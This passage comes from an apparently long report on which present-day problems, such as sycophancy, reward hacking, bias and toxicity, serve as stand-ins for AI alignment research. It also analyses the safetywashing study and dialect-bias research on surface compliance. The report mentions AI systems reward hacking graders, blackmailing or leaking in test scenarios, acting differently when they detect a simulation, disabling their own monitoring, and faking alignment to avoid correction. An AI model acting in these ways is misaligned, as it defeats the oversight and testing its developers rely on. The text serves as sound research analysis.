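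These figures are for testing a finished model. If the developers use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements for the next test, unless they can account for the effect of having seen the old ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly shifts emphasis to the requirements a model does worst on. Under fairly strong assumptions, the combination of models it produces satisfies all the training requirements. They leave open how many training requirements a model must meet before it can be expected to meet others, which is the main question when choosing a stand-in problem.

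### Requirements from situations that don't exist yet

Every guarantee in the paper depends on the chosen population of requirements. If a company writes 3,506 requirements about politeness, the theorem can show whether its chatbot is polite in general, but not whether the chatbot would resist being shut down. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements also make the test look broader than it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they recognise that it might have the same blind spots as the model it is helping to test.

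A more careful company could add requirements about oversight, honesty and the use of computer networks. It would still have trouble with the situations that worry people most. It could require that a superhuman system running most of a country's power supply not deceive its operators, but nobody can collect test examples from that situation because no such system exists. A simulation may help, though its designers have to guess what the situation would be like, and a capable model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave accordingly. The mathematics assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the requirement is about, and more testing can't correct a wrong distribution.

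The idea is still useful for testing claims about transfer between existing problems. Suppose researchers say that training a model to be polite also makes it more honest about its failures. They could train a model only on politeness requirements, then give it impossible coding tasks and count how often it claims to have finished them. The theorem's numbers wouldn't apply, because a new kind of requirement isn't a random draw from the old population. But if politeness training doesn't even improve honesty about code, we have little reason to expect it to help with the power supply.

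### Six criteria

Taken together, these proposals suggest six things to look for in a stand-in problem:

1. Shared cause: the process behind the present-day failure could also produce the future one.
2. Difficulty preserved: the present-day version keeps the feature that makes alignment hard, such as judges who know less than the system.
3. Ground truth available: researchers have some way to find out what the model should have done, apart from the feedback that trained it.
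4. Separable from capability: models don't solve the problem simply by becoming more capable in general.
5. Not already paid for by the market: companies wouldn't do the same work anyway to sell their products.
6. Informative when it fails: if a promising method doesn't work, researchers learn something about whether alignment methods will work.

Shared cause matters most if researchers hope to carry over a technique or a finding, because without it, success on one problem doesn't help with the other. Separability and the market concern whether extra work is worth funding. A problem could have the same cause as alignment and still be a poor choice for a charity if every AI company already has a hundred people working on it. Critch gave preference learning a low score partly for this reason. Cotra also thought it mattered who did the work, because an engineer improving a news feed is less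 likely to keep looking for ways the problem resembles alignment.

Having ground truth tends to conflict with preserving the difficulty of alignment. A problem is easy to study when somebody knows the right answer, but alignment is hard partly because nobody may know it. Sandwiching is a compromise in which the people supervising the model don't know the answer but the people grading the experiment do. Recommender systems keep more of the difficulty but lack ground truth, because researchers can't agree on how to measure what users really want.

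Researchers can also overestimate how much of the difficulty they have captured, because a present-day problem can have the same cause as the future one and still be much easier. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes models that learned to cheat in real training environments and then behaved badly in much more serious ways, yet it calls the misalignment seen so far "the easy version" of the problem.

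### Applying the criteria to seven problems

The ratings below are judgements made for this report, not measurements, and they apply to the way people usually work on each problem. "High" always means the problem does well as a stand-in on that criterion, so a high rating in the market column means companies are unlikely to pay for the work.

| Problem | Shared cause | Difficulty preserved | Ground truth | Separable from capability | Not paid for by market | Informative failure |
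|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filtering | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Demographic bias | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Value-conformity | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Sycophancy | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Faithfulness | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Adversarial robustness | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
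| Reward hacking | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Toxicity filtering is the weakest of these stand-ins for alignment. A model picks up abusive language from its training documents, and no one expects a system to end up deceiving its operators that way. A filter removes the offensive output without changing what the model has learned. People can usually recognise abuse, which provides good ground truth but also makes the problem easy to supervise. Companies have strong reasons to pay for this work. If a filter misses some insults, researchers learn only that they need a better filter.

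Demographic bias is a somewhat better stand-in because a model can learn a pattern its designers never wanted and apply it where they don't notice. A hiring program might use applicants' hobbies as a proxy for their sex. This partly resembles learning the wrong goal, although the program may have correctly learned the pattern in biased hiring decisions. Auditors can compare applications that differ only in the applicant's group, but people disagree about what counts as fair, so bias rates only medium on ground truth. InstructGPT's test results suggest that better general ability doesn't reliably remove the bias.

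To score well on value-conformity, a model mainly needs to understand the question and predict which answer the grader wants, and more capable models are better at both. So although value-conformity sounds closest to alignment, good answers are weak evidence of how the model would act when a different action would bring it more reward. A failure is more informative, because a developer who can't get a model to give the right answers about values has little reason to expect it to act on those values.

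Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise when developers reward a model for pleasing its judges, which is also one way a much more capable system could learn to mislead those judges. Researchers can measure sycophancy cleanly by asking the same factual question several times and changing only the opinion the user expresses. Its difficulty rating is medium because researchers choose questions with known answers. Its market rating is also medium because some customers will pay for honest advice, but many enjoy flattery, and a company that measures satisfaction may end up providing it.

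For faithfulness, the present-day problem is hard for much the same reason as the future one. A person reading a convincing explanation can't tell from the words alone whether it describes what happened inside the model. Researchers can get some ground truth by changing a fact they suspect the model used and seeing whether both its answer and its explanation change, but this rarely reveals the whole process. Customers can't easily check either, so companies have more reason to make explanations pleasant to read than faithful.

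Adversarial robustness gets a medium rating for shared cause because the link Douglas draws to value generalisation is plausible but unproven. It rates well on difficulty because the model must handle the worst input anyone can find, not just typical ones. Ground truth is good when it is clear what the model should have done. Separability depends on the test, because some tests of difficult inputs partly measure how well a model reads. Companies pay for outer defences against misuse but have less reason to fund slow research into why the underlying model is so easy to fool.

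A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they set out to exploit a grader. People worry about the same underlying cause in more capable systems, and greater ability can make the problem worse because the model can find subtler loopholes. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a model writes code that passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input. The difficulty is only medium because researchers can detect this with extra tests the model never saw, whereas a superhuman system might find a loophole in those too. Companies want working code and will pay to stop the cheating their customers notice.

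A different experiment could change several of these ratings. A researcher might train a model to be polite in ordinary conversation, then give it a difficult job with other agents and see whether it stays polite when rudeness would get the job done faster. That would be a much better stand-in than a toxicity filter, though both might be called work on toxic language. Reward hacking would rate lower if researchers only patched each loophole as they found it, because they would be no closer to knowing how to stop the next model from looking for new loopholes.

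## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability

Researchers used to argue, mostly without measurements, about which safety problems would shrink as models became more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with more general ability also scored better on dozens of safety benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. A company might do this in good faith after training a larger model that scores higher on what its staff call a safety test. Ren and colleagues add that people tend to count anything a safety team publishes as safety research, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capability research that way.

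### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues started with 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Next, they used principal component analysis to find which weighted sum of the columns varied most across the models. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score. They analysed 27 base models, which had only been through pretraining, separately from 26 chat models, which had also been fine-tuned. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so one number captured most of the differences between models across the 12 tests.

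They then gave the same models a safety test, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. This correlation uses only the models' ranks. If n models have no tied scores, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is the test's capabilities correlation. It is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are exactly opposite. Five invented models show how it works:

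| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Flattery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | −1.99 | 45 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.70 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.40 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.09 | 75 | 35 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 1.99 | 85 | 50 |

With only two ability tests, and scores that rise together, the first principal component weights the tests equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. The ethics quiz ranks the models almost the same way as the capability score, with only A and B swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A high score on the flattery test means a model resists telling users what they want to hear. Weaker models tend to do better on this test. The squared differences in rank add up to 36, so the correlation is −80%.

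Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by comparing their results with maths scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, which have a correlation of 81.5%. Among chat models, the 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The team counted any correlation below 40% as low.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

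| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models' answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
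| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the facts are given | 76.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Different decisions for different groups | 33.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
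| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by a user | −31.4% |

Ren and colleagues treat MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as alignment benchmarks because they measure how well a model's answers match people's preferences. But people generally prefer answers that are correct and clearly written, so a model can do better on both just by becoming more competent.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem. An honest model says what it believes, but to score well on this benchmark, its beliefs also have to be correct. Sycophancy, which people also discuss as an honesty problem, got worse as models became more capable.

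The results for robustness depend on how the attacks work. A more capable model can answer most of the ANLI questions that earlier models got wrong, but it isn't better at refusing carefully disguised requests. The team found the same split among image models. General accuracy correlated 97.9% with performance on naturally confusing photographs and −41.8% with resistance to small changes calculated to cause errors. Douglas proposes photographs with calculated changes as a stand-in for value generalisation, so his proposal is more distinct from capability than the phrase "adversarial robustness" might suggest.

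Most of the bias benchmarks fell below the 40% line, and Ren and colleagues concluded that they were generally not prone to safetywashing. That is probably right about scale, but the exact figures are imprecise. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, and these models weren't independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions was −37.3% among chat models and +30.8% among base models, while the correlation for CrowS-Pairs was positive among chat models and negative among base models. The results give little reason to expect greater capability to remove these biases, but they don't reliably show whether it makes them worse.

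### Knowing what is moral and acting on it

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, but their scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS mostly tests whether a model can recognise what people would consider wrong, and models that are trained on more text and reason better usually can. MACHIAVELLI places a model in a story where it can lie, harm others or seek power to get ahead. The more capable chat models behaved somewhat worse on it, with a correlation of −46.1% between capability and avoiding power-seeking, although scores varied little between models.

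Ren and colleagues offer the difference between moral knowledge and moral behaviour only as a possible explanation, and they warn against assuming that every test of behaviour is separate from capability. Newer research on agents gives this explanation some support. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two tests of academic knowledge into one score for each of about 20 models. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Some of the weaker models may have behaved well only because they didn't notice that blackmail was an option, in which case their behaviour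 would give no reassurance about stronger models.

The ETHICS result is also a reason to expect value-conformity scores to rise with capability, whatever happens to a model's conduct.

Bias tests can also mix knowledge and conduct. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing when information is missing. BBQ's disambiguated questions supply the missing fact, so they mainly test reading. The designers included them as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported performance on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

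### Separating a safety property from accuracy

Sometimes a different score is enough to remove the influence of capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, a simple version of the score is:

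(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that assigns 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 because it is more accurate. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, while a measure based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

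Wang and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered just as much for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of agents' actions and say whether each is unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones correlated at +0.71 with knowledge, but accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only +0.16. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a worse fault. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would catch every unsafe one, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

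### Separable from capability, relevant to existential risk

A low capabilities correlation doesn't make a benchmark useful. One that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say plainly that a low figure is no proof of quality. Nor does it show that the problem has anything to do with human extinction. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Score rises with capability | Score doesn't rise with capability |
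|---|---|---|
| **More relevant to existential risk** | Understanding what people consider wrong (ETHICS) | Sycophancy; seeking power in MACHIAVELLI |
| **Less relevant to existential risk** | Answering questions about social groups when the facts are given (BBQ, disambiguated) | Preferring stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) |

Ren and colleagues measured only the property that separates the columns. The assignment to rows is a judgement about how a catastrophe might happen, and someone who expects present-day harms to accumulate into one could reasonably move some entries up.

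A system that badly misunderstood what people value could be very dangerous, so understanding human values is relevant to existential risk, but developers will probably get much of that understanding without special effort. Larger models won't by themselves solve the problem of stereotyped sentences, which is a good reason to fund bias research for the sake of the people whom the bias hurts. It isn't evidence that the research also lowers the chance of losing control of a powerful system. Whether it does depends on the other things that make a good stand-in, such as whether the two problems share a cause.

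The right-hand column also mixes two kinds of benchmark. Capability seems to have little effect on CrowS-Pairs, whereas sycophancy gets worse as capability grows. WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, is an extreme case of the second kind. Its score falls as a model learns more, and its correlation with capability is −87.5% for biological weapons. Dangerous knowledge is a kind of capability, so WMDP scores depend on capability. But the negative correlation means that companies will make the problem worse as they build more capable models, unless somebody works on it.

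### Repeating the test on newer models

Ren and colleagues tested openly available models that are now old, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o was clearly more capable than all the chat models in the study. A correlation can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may once have measured something distinct and has since become another test of general ability.

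In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability benchmarks was strongly negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the age of the original sample is no longer a strong objection to the general result.

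The new study is less reassuring about bias than the original. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ, which averages the ambiguous and disambiguated questions, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. This fits the earlier figures for the disambiguated questions, but it matters more now because companies releasing a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. In another test, a model predicts people's incomes from details such as their age, race and education, and loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of existing inequality may therefore score worse. Models' rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were also more alike than their rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A company that reports low bias on one test may have shown only that its model does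 well on that kind of question, and there are some biases that no benchmark covers.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by the same method tended to rank models similarly, sometimes more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. This was clearest when another language model did the grading. Some of the jailbreak tests' low correlations with capability in the original study could therefore come from the grading, because classifiers grade those tests while the capability tests mostly have fixed answers.

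There are better signs that refusal tests measure something apart from capability. The models that refused harmful requests most reliably also tended to refuse harmless ones, which a general ability score wouldn't predict. Among 19 models, Wang and colleagues found that those less willing to carry out harmful tasks as agents also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of +0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. The plausible range was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result can't be extended to safety in general.

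Small samples are a particular danger in this kind of research. Wang and colleagues first tested nine models and found a correlation of 0.85 between knowledge and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records, but it fell to 0.16 with 20 models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for tying what a test measures more carefully to the risk it is meant to assess.

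### What a high correlation leaves open

Even a reliable correlation doesn't show that capability causes better safety scores. A company with a large budget can afford both a bigger model and more careful fine-tuning. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

Contractors preferred the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training, so the training made a large difference. Preference scores also rise with capability across chat models, but comparing those models hides most of the training's effect because all of them have had it. A high correlation between preference scores and capability is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if everyone stopped working on such training, though it may be a reasonable guide to what one more charity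 could add.

Ren and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss scalable oversight. They found that capability had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI. This is a good reason not to report a higher GPQA score as progress on safety. But a sandwiching experiment measures how much a method of supervision helps laypeople who are working with a given model, which can't be inferred from the fact that a larger model knows more of the answers.

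Ren and colleagues reply that researchers seldom keep to such careful comparisons. Early work on image models' robustness to blur and noise adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't. This is a good argument for building the adjustment into the score, as with calibration, but it doesn't show that the problem will go away on its own. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous alignment failures might persist in more capable models without showing up in current benchmarks.

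Ranks also don't measure how safe the best model is. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, fail a safety test once in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 attempts. The capabilities correlation is 100%, and by Ren and colleagues' reasoning researchers should probably work on something else. That may be sensible if a failure means a rude reply, but if it means an agent disabling its own monitoring, one failure in 1,000 attempts is far too many, and a more capable agent could do more damage with each failure.

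## What research on bias and toxicity shows about surface compliance

A test that has little to do with general ability can still give misleading results if developers have trained the model on the kinds of question it asks. The model may then show surface compliance, behaving well on inputs like those in its training or tests but not on others. Alignment researchers worry about this because they hope to predict how a model would act with real power from its answers in a laboratory. Bias researchers have measured surface compliance in widely used language models, and this may be their most useful contribution to alignment.

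### Dialect prejudice

Sociolinguists study prejudice by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers, a method called the matched guise technique. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which was translated as "I am so happy" and so on. The team put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

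The team also asked the models openly about African Americans. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint, lists GPT-4's five strongest associations from each method. They were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" for the open question, and "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for the dialect.

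Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text from the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The trials were artificial, but an employer could easily use a language model to screen applicants' writing.

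Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They rated the models' strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked openly about African Americans, the average rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When dialect was the only clue to race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between the two measures grew from 1.37 to 2.08. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice based on dialect, even though they were better at processing it.

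Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because developers know about open racism and try to remove it. The common datasets for human feedback had no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The study therefore shows that the effects of training against one kind of prejudice didn't carry over to another kind that developers had left out, but not that human feedback would have failed if they had included dialect.

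In the preprint, the team wrote that human feedback teaches models to "superficially conceal" a racism they keep on a deeper level. This wording suggests that a model has one underlying attitude and has learned when to hide it. But the results fit equally well with two separate habits, only one of which the developers changed. The difference matters for alignment because a model that has learned to hide an attitude is a more worrying precedent than one with a habit its developers forgot to correct.

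### Models that pass explicit tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4, which seemed to have almost no bias. For 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, it correctly answered that it had too little information. They then gave it a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect a group with an idea.

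A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two names after each. The names might be Julia and Ben, and the words about weddings and offices. The bias score is the share of wedding words given to Julia, plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. A fully stereotyped split scores 1, and an even split scores 0. If Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29.

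The team tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias for 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black", and it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Its decisions were less biased when it considered only one person at a time.

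GPT-4's decisions also tended to be more biased when its word lists were more stereotyped. A one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the team got this figure by putting both tasks in the same prompt, so the list GPT-4 had just written could have influenced its decision. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, so the figure may be a poor guide to an actual hiring system.

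### How training can make a model miss the subject

Hofmann and Bai also co-wrote *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which tried to explain the difference between open and implicit bias. The study compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave well. The two share the same pretraining, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

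In the explicit prompts, the model had to say whether it agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In the implicit prompts, it had to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should agree with none of the explicit stereotypes and pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Biased answers to explicit prompts | Biased answers to implicit prompts |
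|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Fine-tuning almost removed the open bias and greatly increased the implicit bias. But when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the fine-tuned model gave biased answers to only 38.5% of the implicit prompts, below the neutral rate. When they made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, close to the original result. The fine-tuned model therefore seemed to treat "black" as a colour unless the prompt made clear that race was the subject.

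Sun and colleagues looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from an ambiguous prompt into one that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The copied activity pushed the fine-tuned model's answer towards colour and the base model's answer slightly towards race. They suggest that fine-tuning gave the model safeguards against racist answers, but that the model uses them only when it represents the subject as race.

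If this is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. The team fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each with an answer that treated the words as racial. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Changing only the network's early layers worked just as well. It also reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%, though the model failed to give a proper answer slightly more often.

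The claim that fine-tuning increases implicit bias depends on what counts as racial. Sun and colleagues deliberately count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. Readers who think the model was only connecting a dark colour with unpleasant things will find the result less alarming. Hofmann and colleagues' evidence is less open to this objection, because their models were judging the people who wrote the tweets. Sun and colleagues' 8B model also gave biased answers to most of the explicit prompts before the repair, so the model they analysed didn't show the difference between explicit and implicit bias that they wanted to explain.

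### Whether newer models still show the bias

The models in Hofmann and colleagues' study are now old, but more recent ones still rate African American English lower. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects, keeping the content the same, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

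All 19 models judged the versions in African American English less professional, with an average gap of 77 percentage points. Every model was also less likely to call the writers of these versions hireable, by 31 points on average, and 16 of the 19 rated them less intelligent. One could argue that the judgements of professionalism only reflect how employers tend to hear the dialect, but this is a weaker defence of the judgements about the writers.

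In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. Every model rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. Many audits of hiring discrimination compare names, so Törnberg suspects that developers trained against this well-known test and overcorrected. He couldn't check this because he had no versions of the models from before any such training. An auditor who looked only at names and hiring could conclude that the models had no bias against Black applicants, or even favoured them.

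*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that models' judgements about housing are prejudiced against speakers of Nigerian varieties of English as well as African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger gaps when a model directly compares tweets in two dialects, just as GPT-4 was more biased when Bai and colleagues made it choose between people. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, which doesn't fit the idea that safeguards start working as soon as a subject is mentioned explicitly. However, the prompts named a dialect rather than a race, so the models' training may not have covered them.

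Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging evidence in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned ones did. This suggests that fine-tuning can reduce a bias even when the prompt doesn't openly ask about it.

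In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test, both with and without reasoning before the models answered. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though these models may differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

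The effect was strongest for well-known stereotypes, such as the one linking race with guilt, and Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for words unrelated to social groups. Perhaps reasoning gives a model time to detect that the task involves a stereotype. This would fit Sun and colleagues' explanation, and it would help people whose cases a model identifies as sensitive. But good behaviour that depends on this detection could fail when the subject is unfamiliar.

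### Toxicity classifiers as a flawed proxy

Researchers had already found dialect bias in the programs that companies use to detect abuse. Nobody has a formula that identifies abuse, so developers train a classifier to reproduce the labels that people give to posts. Agreement with those labels is a proxy objective for detecting abuse.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the same correlation, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or written by people who identified themselves as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial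 bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

An average error rate can hide bias against a dialect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% of those in African American English, and a tenth of all harmless posts are in African American English. The overall rate of false alarms is 5.5%, which may seem acceptable to a developer who doesn't measure each dialect separately. The problem is even harder to see if the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels, because flagging a harmless post that those raters mislabeled as abuse then counts as correct.

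The proxy left out fair treatment of people who speak differently from the raters. More labels collected from the same raters in the same way would have made the classifier better at reproducing their judgement. Sap and colleagues found that giving raters better information helped, since raters who were told that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Alignment researchers who want to help people supervise more capable systems need results like this, although adding one fact won't solve most of their problems.

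A biased classifier can also pass its errors on to a chatbot. If developers reward the chatbot for a low toxicity score, it can improve its score by insulting people less or by avoiding African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence of a similar problem in language model training, where filters disproportionately remove the dialect from the data and reward models often score other text higher. Törnberg found that 18 of his 19 models still rated the same messages as more toxic when he wrote them in the dialect.

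### What alignment researchers can learn

The cases resemble an alignment failure because the training rewarded a simpler lesson as much as the intended one. Suppose developers want a model to treat people equally and reward it for respectful answers to questions about race. A model that becomes careful whenever someone mentions race earns the same reward as one that treats everyone equally. The two models behave differently only when race is relevant and nobody mentions it, as in the dialect tests. Similarly, an AI agent that learns to obey only when supervision is obvious could earn the same reward as one that would obey regardless.

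The tests failed for a similar reason. Testers and developers both thought of bias mainly as hostile statements about named groups, so the tests checked for much the same problems that the training had addressed. Karnofsky and others had already described the general danger, but alignment researchers can still learn from seeing it occur in real products, where nobody had trained a model to fail for an experiment.

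The studies also suggest that researchers can test models better by changing a detail that the training probably ignored, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and looking for patterns across many decisions that seem harmless separately. Sun and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid a sensitive concept may make it worse at noticing when the concept matters. It would be worth testing whether a model that has learned never to discuss deception also becomes worse at recognising it in another agent's plans.

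These findings only partly resemble the most feared alignment failures, however, because nothing in these studies suggests that the models were trying to look unbiased to avoid correction. Hofmann and colleagues exposed the prejudice by changing the dialect, whereas a scheming model might notice the new test and behave well on that too. Sun and colleagues caution against comparing their models too closely with people, who may avoid the subject of race for strategic reasons.

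The models didn't resist correction either. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples greatly reduced the bias in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes another fine-tuning method that narrows the gap between dialects. By contrast, a system that wanted to keep its goals might pretend to have learned what developers were trying to teach it.

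Bias researchers also knew where to look, because they could adapt methods that psychologists and linguists had used for decades to study how people who sincerely reject racism can still discriminate. Nobody has a similar record of how superhuman systems fail. The bias studies are therefore good evidence that passing a familiar test can mean little, but they are much less useful for learning how to catch a system that is trying to pass.

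### Filtering outputs and changing the model

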